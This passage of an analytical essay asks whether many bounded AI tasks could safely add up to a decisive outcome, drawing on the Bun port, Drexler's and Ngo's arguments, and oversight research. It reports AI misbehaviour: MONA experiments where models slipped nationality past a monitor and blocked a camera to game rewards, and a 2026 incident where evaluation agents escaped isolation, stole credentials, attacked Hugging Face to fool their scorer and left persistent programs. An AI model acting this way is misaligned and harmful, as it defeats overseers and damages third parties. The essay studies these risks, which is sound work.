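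Integration also required some decisions about the whole program. Sumner wanted to split the Rust version into about 100 separately compiled units, but some of the old code had circular dependencies, which such units cannot have. He ran one workflow to decide where the code should go and another to move it. This exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, which the workflow could then divide among the agents by unit.

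Sumner monitored the agents for most of the 11 days. When he found a recurring fault, he usually had Claude change the instructions that caused it instead of fixing the code by hand. His role as an integrator was much like George Low's on Apollo, except that Low reviewed individual changes, while Sumner mostly revised the process that produced them.

Bun's tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could be used to check both versions. The Linux suite had more than 60,000 tests, containing nearly 1.4 million individual checks. In the first full run, 972 test files failed. Two days later, only 23 did. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms, and he says nobody skipped or deleted a test to make the suite pass.

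Even so, he reports 19 known cases in which something that used to work had broken, all since fixed. In one, an agent had temporarily set the size of a storage block to 64, with a comment that a later phase should supply the real value, which was 2,048. No later phase did, so the program could keep track of only 270,272 long filenames instead of 8.4 million. When real projects reached the new limit, they triggered an old mistake that the agents had copied from Zig, and Bun crashed. The wrong switches in Apollo 13's oxygen tank had gone unnoticed in much the same way.

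Some outside evidence suggests that the translation is in use. Willison (2026) reports on his blog that he searched the copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on his computer and found the names of 563 Rust source files, including parts of Bun. His check confirms that Anthropic shipped the new version, but it cannot show how well that version works.

### How much of the answer already existed

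Sumner began Bun in April 2021, so the agents inherited five years of decisions about what it should do. An agent unsure how a function should behave could check the original Zig file. The main information missing from the old code was how long each piece of memory had to last, and much of the preparation went into working that out.

In a guide to such projects, Anthropic treats the old code as the specification and the test suite as a "built-in referee". It tells engineers to have a test suite or similar check before they start, and to make sure that deliberately broken code fails it.

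The guide also describes a project with more design freedom. Mike Krieger, who helps lead an experimental group at Anthropic, had agents rewrite an internal tool from Python into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. He wanted a new structure, so the agents could not translate the code line by line. Krieger ran the whole rewrite three times, revising his instructions between runs, and kept only the third version.

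Krieger had no test suite that would work on both versions, so he had Claude write a script that ran seven realistic scenarios through the old and new programs and compared the results. After the new program passed, Claude designed a wider set of tests and spent four nights running them and fixing what broke. These tests found small faults that the seven scenarios had missed. The agents could choose how to structure the new program, but the old one still determined what it should do.

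A software project can throw away a complete attempt twice, which the Manhattan Project and Apollo could not do. Groves had to commit to factories before he knew whether they would work, and NASA could not build a spare Saturn V just to improve its instructions. Software projects can leave some of the planning that those programmes did in advance until after a failed attempt. This saves less when an attempt involves a factory or a slow physical experiment.

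### Teams of agents compared with one agent

Neither port shows whether many agents were better than one, because nobody gave the same job to a single agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made that comparison on smaller tasks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, with the same tools and roughly the same total computing for each arrangement. In one arrangement, a coordinating agent divided the task among others and combined their answers:

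| Task | Average score, one agent | Average score, coordinated team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% |
| Searching the web | 32% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% |
| Work in a computer terminal | 34% | 28% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% |

The financial tasks were easy to split. One agent could read news and regulation, another company filings, and a third could look at operations. The coordinator needed only their findings. To make a wall in Minecraft, a player looks up the recipe, puts the stone in the right places and makes it. A team of agents divided these steps, with one handling the recipe, another the inventory and a third making the wall, although the lookup was instant and every agent could see the inventory. Their messages used up computing that a single agent could have spent on the task.

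Across all the arrangements and tasks, teams did on average almost exactly as well as single agents, but results ranged from 81% better to 70% worse. Teams tended to do worse where one agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, though there were exceptions. On the office tasks, a single agent scored 63%, and a team whose members discussed the problem without a coordinator scored 66%. The researchers' formula accounts for less than 40% of the variation in scores, although it picks the best of the five arrangements 87% of the time.

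They also estimate that mistakes caused 17 times as much extra work when agents worked separately as when there was one agent, but only about four times as much when a coordinator checked the results. But teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as one agent did. To classify what went wrong, the researchers followed Cemri and colleagues, who had identified fourteen kinds of failure in such teams and sorted them into three groups: poor specification, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking.

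The models date from 2025 and the teams had no more than four members. Newer models will probably pass the 45% mark on many of these tasks, which would weaken the case for dividing them. If so, people who want bounded tasks for safety may have to accept worse performance on work that a single agent could do.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studies larger teams of agents that build web applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. With more agents, both the tokens per agent and the total increased. These figures measure token use, not the quality of the applications. Sumner could still use 64 agents, probably because an agent translating one file into Rust seldom had to ask the others anything. The guide and the table already covered most of what they would have discussed.

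Team size is a separate matter from whether dividing a job helps at all. Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OneDayAgent*, tried to separate the benefit of dividing work from the benefit of checking it. Their system handles everyday requests, such as researching a subject and preparing slides. A model splits the request into at most six subtasks and does them in order. Each subtask gets the answers and files from earlier ones, but not the full record of how the model produced them. At the end, the model compares the finished product with the original request and repairs what is missing. The researchers ran the same 104 tasks with each feature turned on or off:

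| Version | Score (out of 1) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.771 | 28 minutes |
| Dividing only | 0.804 | 38 minutes |
| Final check only | 0.804 | 30 minutes |
| Both | 0.821 | 54 minutes |

The final check improved the score as much as dividing the work did, and took far less time. The system also made repairs about twice as often when it had divided the task (8.6% of cases versus 3.9%). This would make sense if pieces that work separately sometimes fail to fit together, but the difference is only about five tasks. The scores are also close and were assigned by another AI model, so the order of the versions is less certain than it looks in the table.

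### Who did the integrating

People divided the largest jobs. Where a model did the dividing, the tasks were much smaller:

| Case | Who divided the work | What each worker saw | Who joined the results | How they were checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Million-move puzzle | The researchers | Rules, strategy, disk positions and last move | A script | Votes on each move |
| Bun | Sumner, with Claude's help | One file and the shared guides | Agents, under Sumner's supervision | Reviewers, the compiler and the old program's tests |
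| Financial analysis | A coordinating agent | Part of the question | The coordinating agent | By the coordinating agent |
| Everyday requests | A model | One subtask and the results of earlier ones | The same model | By the model, against the original request |

Meyerson and colleagues could use a script as the integrator because they had settled every conflict between the steps in advance. Integrating the work on Bun took more judgment, partly because its files depended on each other in ways that no single translator could see. The Bun project is the better guide to large engineering jobs. One person could supervise 64 agents because most disagreements could be settled objectively, by compiling the code and testing whether the new program gave the same output as the old one.

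Without an old program to copy, someone in Sumner's position would have had to decide many of those questions himself, as Oppenheimer's laboratory did with implosion. So far these cases are good evidence that AI systems can carry out a large project once somebody has specified it, but much weaker evidence that they can specify one.

### Research without an answer to copy

In open-ended research, there is no old program to consult. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tests agents on such research by giving them the main question of a good unpublished paper. The people who wrote that paper then grade the agents' work. The researchers running the test call this a shadow evaluation. They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, and gave the agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

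The agents did all the engineering without human help but could not make substantial progress on either research question. The engineering was the part most like the Bun port, because it is immediately obvious that something is wrong when a program does not run. The wrong choice of experiment is harder to notice, because the experiment can still run perfectly.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders were not neutral. They understood the questions better than an ordinary reviewer would, but after months on one approach, they might have been slow to see the merit of another. The study still has an advantage over most tests of agents, which use narrow problems with answers a computer can check and leave out the part of research that was hardest for the agents.

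The agents also took on each question as a whole, so this was not a test of bounded tasks. If a researcher had chosen the experiments and assigned them to the agents one at a time, the same systems might have done useful work, much as the people who ran calculations for the physicists at Los Alamos did.

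## Could a sequence of bounded AI tasks produce a decisive outcome?

Agents that can do a project's engineering but cannot choose its experiments still need somebody to assign the work. The argument that such assignments could add up to a decisive outcome has four premises:

1. Somebody can divide the work that leads to the outcome into bounded tasks.
2. AI systems can do each of those tasks.
3. Somebody can join the results.
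4. Somebody can catch serious mistakes before it is too late to correct them.

If all four are true, people could reach the outcome without building any AI system that pursues it.

The Manhattan Project and Apollo satisfied the same premises with human workers, though less neatly than the list suggests. The Manhattan Project's leaders had to divide the work again when the plutonium gun failed, and they began building K-25 before they knew it could work. Combining the results required officials with authority over every part. Segrè caught the danger at Oak Ridge in time, but NASA dealt with the danger in its spacecraft cabin only after the Apollo 204 fire. Apollo recovered because NASA could still redesign the next spacecraft. A mistake that destroyed the whole programme, or harmed people far outside it, would have been much harder to recover from.

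A planner who wanted all four premises proved in advance would never have started either programme. But in both cases the "somebody" in the premises was a group of people who knew the whole goal. Anyone who wants to replace the workers with AI systems still has to say who will do that group's job.

### Drexler's proposal

Drexler's answer is that people would produce a decisive outcome with a great deal of help from AI. He developed the idea in documents he shared between 2016 and 2018, when most writers on AI safety imagined advanced AI as a single agent that made and carried out its own plans. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of it as Comprehensive AI Services, a growing collection of services that each perform some task. One service would be developing new services, so the collection could eventually do anything that a single general system could.

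In his account, a bounded task also has limits on its side effects. For example, one system would study the biology of cancer by running experiments in particular laboratories, and another system would write up the results.

Drexler chose cancer because Nate Soares, another writer on AI safety, had worried that a superintelligent system told to cure it might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler replied that nobody needs to give any system that assignment. Medical research already consists of many jobs, such as developing techniques, running experiments, modelling cells, comparing proposals and managing budgets. Regulators, doctors and patients oversee parts of it, often because the law requires them to. Different AI systems could take over these jobs, and curing cancer would be the purpose of the whole arrangement without being in anyone's instructions.

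Drexler worked out the division in more detail for engineering design. One system talks with people to find out what they want. Another turns their informal description into technical specifications. Others generate possible designs, simulate them, score them against the specifications and try again. Good designs go into a library for later projects, and people screen a design with AI help before anyone builds it. He pointed out that human engineers already organize design in roughly this way. He argued that putting all the steps inside one opaque system would hide them but not remove the need to perform them.

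People would still make the strategic decisions. Drexler expected AI systems to take over choices that depend on speed, such as guiding a missile, but he thought quality mattered more than speed in strategy. "If AI systems can make excellent decisions, then they can suggest excellent options," he wrote, and a person can choose among those. His example was American nuclear strategy, which officials have revised over decades even though it allows for a response within minutes.

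Large language models complicated this picture. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a critique written more than four years after Drexler's report, objects that he had neglected foundation models, which companies train once on very broad data and then adapt to many uses. His report could leave readers expecting a separate model, trained from scratch, for every task in the economy. In his retrospective, *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler conceded that the technology had moved far from anything he anticipated but thought his general model still fitted quite well.

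Drexler's later "open agency" model suits language models better, because it divides work into roles and, as he notes, one very capable model could fill any or all of them. People give a goal to several models, which produce competing plans. Other models compare and criticize the plans. Task-oriented agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with schedules and budgets, while independent monitors supply the information that people need to revise it. In his small-scale example, a system suggests several trips, the traveller picks one, and the bounded task is to make the reservations. He thinks the pattern best fits jobs that combine many skills over a long time, such as building a factory or developing a drug.

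In *The Platform*, Drexler argues that even planning a project that spans decades, which looks like the least bounded part of the job, can be a bounded task, because the model writes the plan and stops, and people will discard most of the plans they get. But a plan that people adopt can determine thousands of later tasks, so the length of the planning task is a poor measure of its influence.

*Framework for a Hypercapable World* combines these parts into an arrangement in which competing systems propose plans, people choose among them with advice from other systems, bounded systems do the work, and further systems assess the results. Drexler's main evidence that this could work is still the comparison with human institutions. He has not tested the whole arrangement on a large project, and AI projects such as the translation of Bun cover only some of its parts.

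### Ngo's objection

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a response to Drexler's report, AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed that AI services would probably be able to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly all of them. But he argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weaker ones are harder to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

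Ngo's example of work that is hard to divide was the essay he was writing. He had formed an overall impression of Drexler's ideas through conversation and reading. He had to keep that impression in mind most of the time, along with much background knowledge, and he kept revising it as he wrote. He could not see how to split the understanding of an idea among several services, or what a service that understood the idea would pass to another that wrote essays. The first service would have to pass on nearly all of its understanding.

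He objected to requiring that people specify, or even understand, the parts of an AI system and the interfaces between them, though he did not deny that a capable system might have separate parts. AI systems that learned their own internal structure were already outperforming ones that people had designed piece by piece. A developer who insisted on parts that people could understand might therefore lose to one who did not.

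Language models have weakened Ngo's example, because one model can now read a report and write an essay about it in a single bounded task. But the fact that one model does both supports his other argument, that many services would need the same mental faculties and so it would be more efficient to combine them in one system. Drexler can accept this, since the open agency model lets the same system fill several roles. The remaining dispute is about how much of a job has to stay together in one task. Unlike an essay, the design of the implosion bomb was too large to assign whole, and it occupied a laboratory for more than a year.

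Ngo also doubted that combining many services would be easy. A system that did this for unfamiliar work would need a broad understanding of the world, and it might have to follow a complicated plan for a very long time. He guessed that Drexler would divide this system into bounded services too, in which case they disagreed about whether the divided version could keep up with a unified one. Oppenheimer's proposal to feed Abelson's uranium into Y-12 supports Ngo's view that combining services requires broad knowledge.

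If Ngo is right, a sequence of bounded tasks might still reach its goal, but later than a unified agent would. The delay would not matter much for a new vaccine, which helps people no matter who develops it first. But in a race between rival states, the slower method could fail even if every task succeeded.

### Pivotal acts and pivotal processes

For writers on AI safety, the decisive outcome is often to keep anyone from building an AI system that destroys humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of that danger, calls an action large enough to achieve this a pivotal act. His usual example is to burn all the GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI models. He argues that no "weak" pivotal act exists, because an AI system too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop every other developer in the world. He adds that if a safe and easy method existed, people could use it now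 without waiting for AI.

Andrew Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, agrees that a single act of this size would be unsafe and concludes that nobody should plan one. A laboratory that intended to destroy everyone else's chips would frighten its rivals into moving faster. It would also have to hire people willing to violate property rights and national borders, and its managers might reasonably worry about what else those people would do.

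Critch prefers a pivotal process, in which many institutions each bring about part of the change. He imagines an "AI immune system" that makes the internet much more secure and includes a network of devices that can use an electromagnetic pulse to disable computers that appear to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed, built and installed the devices in their own territories. Critch admits that the example needs many more details, and he does not predict that humanity will manage the coordination.

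Yudkowsky replied that the plan sounded mild only because it was vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are. Another reader thought the devices might amount to missiles and asked what would happen if a system in the United States decided that a rogue AI was running in China or Russia. A third argued that software able to recognize rogue AI would have to be so complicated that a clever AI could probably hack it.

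Bounded tasks partly avoid Yudkowsky's argument, which concerns the strength of one system. No calutron operator could have changed the balance of power alone, but thousands of them helped to do it. Yudkowsky could still ask why people don't do all these weak tasks now. Often they don't because there are far too many. For instance, rewriting the world's insecure software would take more skilled programmers than anyone could hire, and AI systems could supply that labour in bulk.

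The immune system divides fairly well into technical tasks, but it also depends on political agreements that AI systems cannot make on anyone's behalf. Engineering alone will not get a government to agree to let outsiders monitor its computers, for example. Drexler similarly says that making catastrophic goals impossible to achieve does not require an AI agent that dominates the world, but may require a degree of human coordination that is hard to get.

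Drexler's preferred outcome is also defensive. In 2019 he described an "AI-stable world" that could coexist with hostile AI systems. AI systems would first compete to design attacks and defences in simulations deliberately tilted in the attackers' favour. People would then build the defences with an ample margin of safety, watch for dangerous physical capabilities, and act against threats. The design work divides naturally into separate tasks that can each be scored. Monitoring and enforcement raise the same questions that Yudkowsky put to Critch. Drexler calls his account an abstract sketch.

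He also distinguishes abilities that are enormous by present standards from abilities that far exceed everybody else's at the time. Only the second kind can win a contest. The United States had that kind for a few years after 1945, when no other state could make nuclear weapons. If several states can buy similar AI services, finishing the same 10,000 tasks may give none of them an advantage. A government that wants to win must therefore also assume, as a fifth premise, that its rivals cannot match or block the result. A defensive outcome does not need this premise, because protection works just as well, or better, when everyone has it.

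### How AI work would differ

*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, by Martin and Halina, criticizes people who call for a crash programme to develop AI. It compares the bomb with AI itself, whereas Drexler proposes using AI to make something else. Two of its five differences are still relevant to any goal that someone might divide among AI systems.

Scientists had done most of the difficult science before the Manhattan Project began. By 1942 it could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, including the discovery of fission. Martin and Halina say that very little nuclear physics remained to be done, which is slightly too strong given what Segrè discovered about reactor-made plutonium. A government that asked AI systems for a cure for dementia would start from a much less complete science, and it might not know which tasks to assign.

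The other difference is that the problem was narrow and success was obvious. The project had to pack enough of the right kind of atom into a small enough space, and after the Trinity test everyone on it knew they had succeeded. Martin and Halina contrast this with artificial general intelligence, since researchers do not agree on how they would recognize it. The defensive outcomes that Critch and Drexler want would also be hard to confirm. Simulated attacks can expose weak defences, but unlike the Trinity test they cannot prove success, because a defence has to hold against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

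Martin and Halina think the electrical grid is a better comparison for AI. Private companies built it piece by piece while people disagreed about its form and who should control it, and it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. The grid had no single director like Groves or Webb, yet it lastingly changed what people could do. This makes it a more encouraging precedent for Critch's pivotal process than the bomb or Apollo, although its builders did not have to finish before a rival or a catastrophe overtook them.

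Human workers in narrow jobs also used judgement that their instructions did not require, as with Segrè's question about the uranium solution and the punched-card operators' coloured cards. The surviving stories cannot show how often this happened, but a plan that worked with people might fail with AI systems that did exactly as instructed.

A modern language model may well know that water slows neutrons, but it may not mention the danger unless its task gives it enough information to notice the problem and somewhere to report it. One agent on the Bun translation left a comment about the temporary size of a storage block, but nobody acted on it. Giving every task a place for such warnings would take little effort, but people would have to make time to read them.

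Both projects were also expensive in ways that AI could change. The Manhattan Project paid for parallel routes to bomb material, and Apollo paid for repeated tests. If three independent routes each have a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

AI systems can make it much easier to try parallel routes if each route is a program, as Mike Krieger's was, but not if it needs a factory. Parallel attempts by AI systems may also be less independent than they look. If three copies of one model all make the same mistake about a material, running all three is only about as likely to succeed as running one.

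### The time people need for checking

AI systems can also finish pieces of work faster than people can combine them. If they produce 10,000 outputs, such as drawings of parts, and a person needs six minutes to review each one, the reviews take 1,000 hours. That is 25 weeks of full-time work for one person, or one week for 25 people.

If 100 systems work at once and each task takes 15 minutes, they will finish all 10,000 tasks in 25 hours. Making the systems ten times as fast would save 22.5 hours but would not shorten the review, which takes 1,000 hours at six minutes per task. These figures are invented, and six minutes is optimistic for reviewing anything complicated. At the pace of George Low's board on Apollo, reviewing 10,000 changes would have taken about twelve years.

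Reviewers do not have to look at work that a machine can check, which is why one person could supervise the translation of Bun. They could save time on the rest by reviewing a random sample. A sample of 500 outputs would take only 50 hours. If 100 of the 10,000 outputs were wrong, the sample would contain about five of them on average and would have a more than 99% chance of containing at least one, so the reviewers would almost certainly learn that there was a problem.

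Sampling is much worse at finding a rare mistake. If only one output is wrong, the chance that it is among the 500 is 5%. If the reviewers find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that the full set contains fewer than about 60. Sixty crooked labels might not matter, but one type of switch with the wrong rating was enough to wreck the Apollo 13 mission.

The reviewers could instead join the outputs into 100 groups of 100 and spend an hour testing each assembled group. The tests take 100 hours. When a group fails, they review everything in it, which takes another ten hours. How much this saves depends on how common mistakes are:

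| Method | Hours if 100 outputs are wrong | Hours if one output is wrong | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every output | 1,000 | 1,000 | Conflicts between outputs that look correct separately |
| Review a random 500 | 50 | 50 | Most individual mistakes |
| Test 100 groups and search those that fail | About 730 | 110 | Mistakes that the test does not trigger, and conflicts between groups |

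With 100 mistakes scattered at random, about 63 of the groups will contain at least one, so the reviewers still have to search most of the outputs. Grouping works well only when mistakes are rare. A test also has to reproduce the conditions that matter, which the tests of Apollo 13's oxygen tank did not.

Reviewing every output is slow and still leaves most of the integration undone, because the reviewer looks at one output at a time. Comparing every pair of outputs would take about five million hours at six minutes per pair, so whoever divides the work has to keep most outputs from affecting each other.

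Drexler expects AI systems to do much of the criticism and to direct people's limited attention to where it is needed. Suppose AI reviewers approve 9,500 outputs and send the 500 most doubtful ones to people. Checking those takes 50 hours of human time, the same as checking 500 chosen at random, and should find far more of the mistakes. This would not help if the AI reviewers could not recognize a mistake because they lacked the same fact as the systems that did the work, or if the systems were colluding.

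He also argues that people need not slow the work down, because they can set its goals and monitor it from outside without taking part in each step. But his argument is about basic AI research, which produces tools such as better training methods. He expects many projects to need extensive human involvement when AI systems build things that affect the world directly. Most steps towards a new defence system or medical treatment would involve this more direct kind of work.

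A planner with too few reviewers could make the tasks larger. If 1,000 tasks replaced the 10,000 and each took half an hour to review, total review time would fall from 1,000 hours to 500, but each AI system would do ten times as much work before anyone checked it.

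## Would humans stay in control of such a sequence?

Reviewers who caught every mistake would know that each task was done correctly, but not whether anyone controlled the combined result. The calutron operators at Y-12 had some of the narrowest jobs on the Manhattan Project, but their machines enriched uranium for the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima.

### Limits on tasks, knowledge and combined effect

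The operators' instructions limited what they did, and the secrecy rules limited what they could find out, but neither restricted what somebody else could do with the uranium. Restricting that would have required a limit on the combined effect, such as a law forbidding the president to use a new weapon without the consent of Congress, and the project had no such limit. Roosevelt and then Truman had the power to decide whether to use the bomb, and most of their advisers had helped to run the project.

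The same gap can arise with AI systems. Suppose one system compiles a list of an electricity company's staff, another drafts friendly emails, and a third writes a program that copies files. A reviewer might reasonably approve all three tasks, but someone could combine the results to break into the company. To prevent that, a reviewer has to know which outputs will be combined and have the power to refuse.

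People could lose control of a sequence if the AI systems steered it toward something nobody wanted. They could also lose control to a small group that used obedient AI systems to do something everyone else would have stopped. Dividing the work should make it harder for the AI systems to steer the sequence, but it may make it easier for a small group to misuse them.

### Plans that people can read

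An AI system that has only one part of a plan can do little to change the rest. A calutron operator who wanted to sabotage the project could have spoiled some uranium, but she could not have chosen a different target or timed a mistake to do the most harm, because she did not know there was a target or a schedule.

Drexler also argues that a single agent that both plans and acts may keep its plan in its internal workings, where nobody can read it. If one system writes the plan and others carry it out, the plan has to be in a form the others can follow. People may be able to read it too, though he says this comes "with caveats", and they can reject any plan that is poorly explained. The goal is also outside the system, in the request people give it, so they can change the goal by changing the request.

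One reviewer could need about half a year to read 10,000 outputs. A readable document can also carry information that its readers miss. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes an example that researchers at Google DeepMind produced with invented loan applications.

An AI system rewrote each loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then approved or refused the loan based on the rewritten text alone. A second model monitored the rewritten text and penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers had made up the applications so that the applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time, and nationality indicated it every time. A system that could get the nationality past the monitor would therefore score higher.

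After ordinary training, the system did so. In one example, the researchers gave it two applications that were identical except that one applicant was Welsh and the other English. Both earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The rewritten text for the Welsh applicant highlighted a very low debt-to-income ratio, while the one for the English applicant warned of very little disposable income. Neither text mentioned nationality, and the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. A person who read only one of the texts would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

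### Training on one step at a time

The loan system had learned to use one step to set up the next through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. When a job has several steps, how much ordinary training strengthens an early step depends partly on later rewards. Training can therefore strengthen a step that nobody would have approved of if it made a high reward possible later. Farquhar and colleagues use the term multi-step reward hacking for cases where a system earns a high reward through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps.

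Their remedy is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. Training judges each step without counting any later reward. That alone could make the system short-sighted, so an overseer looks at each step, predicts how useful it will be for the rest of the job, and adds a reward for approval. The overseer may be a person, a model or a written rule. If r is the immediate reward and a is the approval, and the discount that researchers often apply to later rewards is left out, then at step i the two kinds of training try to maximize

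ordinary training: r_i + r_(i+1) + … + r_T

MONA: r_i + a_i

where T is the last step.

The researchers' programming test shows the difference. A model first wrote ten test cases for a program and then wrote the program. It earned a reward for tests that were valid and correct, and another for a program that passed them. Nobody scored whether the tests covered the whole problem. With invented numbers, the rewards might look like this:

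| Strategy | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Trivial tests | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Ordinary training is based on the totals, so it favours trivial tests. MONA uses only the first column when training the test-writing step, so it does not favour them. In the experiment, the model with ordinary training got higher marks on its own tests than the MONA model did, but it did badly on a separate set of good tests that the researchers had held back, where the MONA model did better.

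MONA also removed the hidden signal from the loan applications. The system scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application no longer affected its decisions. The third test was a simple grid game in which a system earned one point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost a hundredth of a point for every step. The game ended when a camera detected a box going in. A system trained to look far enough ahead used one box to block the camera and then pushed both boxes into the hole. A system that looked only one step ahead and was guided by good approval pushed in one box and finished.

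The overseer has to judge a step by whether it looks sensible, not by its outcome. In one version of the loan test, approval depended on the decision that a fixed copy of the model then made. The system learned to slant its summaries again, and the copy used the applicant's nationality though the text never mentioned it. The requirement is awkward for anyone running a large project, since results are often the easiest thing to judge by. A manager who rewarded every AI system in a sequence for the success of the whole would bring back the incentive that MONA removes.

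Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method has other limits. It does not prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected answers. The system still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step. The method also removes only the incentive that comes from reinforcement learning, so a system could still cheat because of a disposition it acquired in some other way. And it probably reduces performance, because the overseer will not approve a brilliant step that no human understands. Their example is a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder. In January 2025 they did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, whose failures seemed limited enough to detect and correct.

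The experiments are also small. They used a modest model, and two of the three had only two steps. The researchers also designed all three so that ordinary training would be likely to go wrong. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how the incentive works than of how much safer a large project would be.

MONA's advice on step size is useful to anyone dividing work. A step should be no larger than people can evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than one in which the system could do unacceptable harm. Making tasks ten times larger to save reviewers' time might break both rules. MONA also shows that a deadline is not enough, because a system can learn over many rounds of training to use even an hour-long task to prepare for what comes next.

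### People who cannot refuse

MONA deals with AI systems that steer a project away from what people intended. It does not help when the people in charge intend something terrible. Human workers have sometimes protected against that, but only when they knew what they were helping to do. Scientists who knew about the bomb signed petitions about it, but the calutron operators could not object because they did not know they were helping to build it.

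Dividing work also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible afterwards. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He argued that when many officials contribute to a decision, it is difficult even in principle to say who is morally responsible. He still wanted to judge officials individually, by what each had contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excused it. The operators have a good excuse by that test, but Groves does not.

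If AI systems take over the operators' jobs, most of the work is no longer done by people whom anyone could blame. Responsibility falls on those who divided the work and those who approved its parts. Someone who approved hundreds of outputs, spending six minutes on each, has contributed a great deal to the result but could truthfully say they didn't know about most of it.

Refusal can also stop a project before the harm is done. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that people who wanted to seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, which has been a check on them. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can leak a plan. AI systems that did the soldiers' and officials' work could remove that check.

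As a rough illustration, suppose a plot needs the knowing help of 100 people, and each independently has a 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. If AI systems replace 95 of them, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. Secrecy also lowers the chance of exposure, because people who do not know about a plot cannot expose it. Groves used secrecy to reduce the number of people who could object to the bomb, without replacing anyone.

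One reader of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that a plotter would be taking a risk too. He would have to trust the AI systems to seize power for him, and he could not easily use people to control them, since the point was to do without people. The reader thought such an attempt would make it very easy for systems with goals of their own to take power themselves.

AI workers could be told enough about the purpose of their tasks to refuse them. This gives up some of the protection of keeping them ignorant, since a system that has been given the plan can also identify where to interfere with it. It also assumes that a system will refuse to do what it recognizes as wrong.

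### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It gave tens of thousands of agents separate tasks and meant to isolate them from one another, but some found each other, organized themselves and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, sent two of its researchers and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI to study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also got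 into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

Each agent ran in its own closed environment, but the separation failed because they all fetched software from the same internal store, which nobody had designed to keep its users apart. The agents discovered that they could leave notes for one another there. The storeroom walls at Oak Ridge had a similar weakness, because neutrons could pass through them.

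OpenAI had already seen part of the problem. On 26 June agents gained administrator access to the store, which they were already using to exchange messages. On 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI began a security investigation, paused some evaluations and worked on the flaw that had given the agents administrator access. On 6 July it moved to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the old messages, and on 7 July it approved a restart. By the following evening new agents were writing to each other again. OpenAI seems to have treated the outage mainly as a software fault. All the agents could still reach the same store, and they still tended to look for each other.

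The incident also tests Drexler's claim that a bounded task gives an AI system no reason to gather resources or power. Every agent had a bounded task, with one program to break into, one permitted way of doing so and a fixed budget. But the test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible to complete in the permitted way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for a way to fool the scoring system, and that search led them to Hugging Face, where they hoped to learn how the scoring worked.

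Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 66 in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials. An AI system produced these counts from the agents' chains of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it acts, and the investigators did not check them in detail. Still, the agents clearly did acquire resources, and they did so to complete bounded tasks. One investigator, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot. A reader replied that the explanation might be simple, since a system that tries very hard to complete a task can find it useful to communicate, hide information and influence the evaluator.

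Drexler could fairly answer that these tasks were badly designed. An agent with days of budget left and no honest way to pass had little reason to stop. If OpenAI had rewarded agents for reporting that a task was impossible, many might have done so. But anyone who writes thousands of tasks will write some impossible ones by accident, so the arrangement has to be safe even when some tasks are flawed.

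The effects of a task also sometimes continued after it ended, because the agents had created a shared project with no definite end point. The agent that set up the main message board had a limited budget. When a second agent appeared with the same assignment and a much larger budget, the first passed on its notes so that the second could continue the research. Other agents left behind programs that would report on the scoring after the agents had stopped running. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the group.

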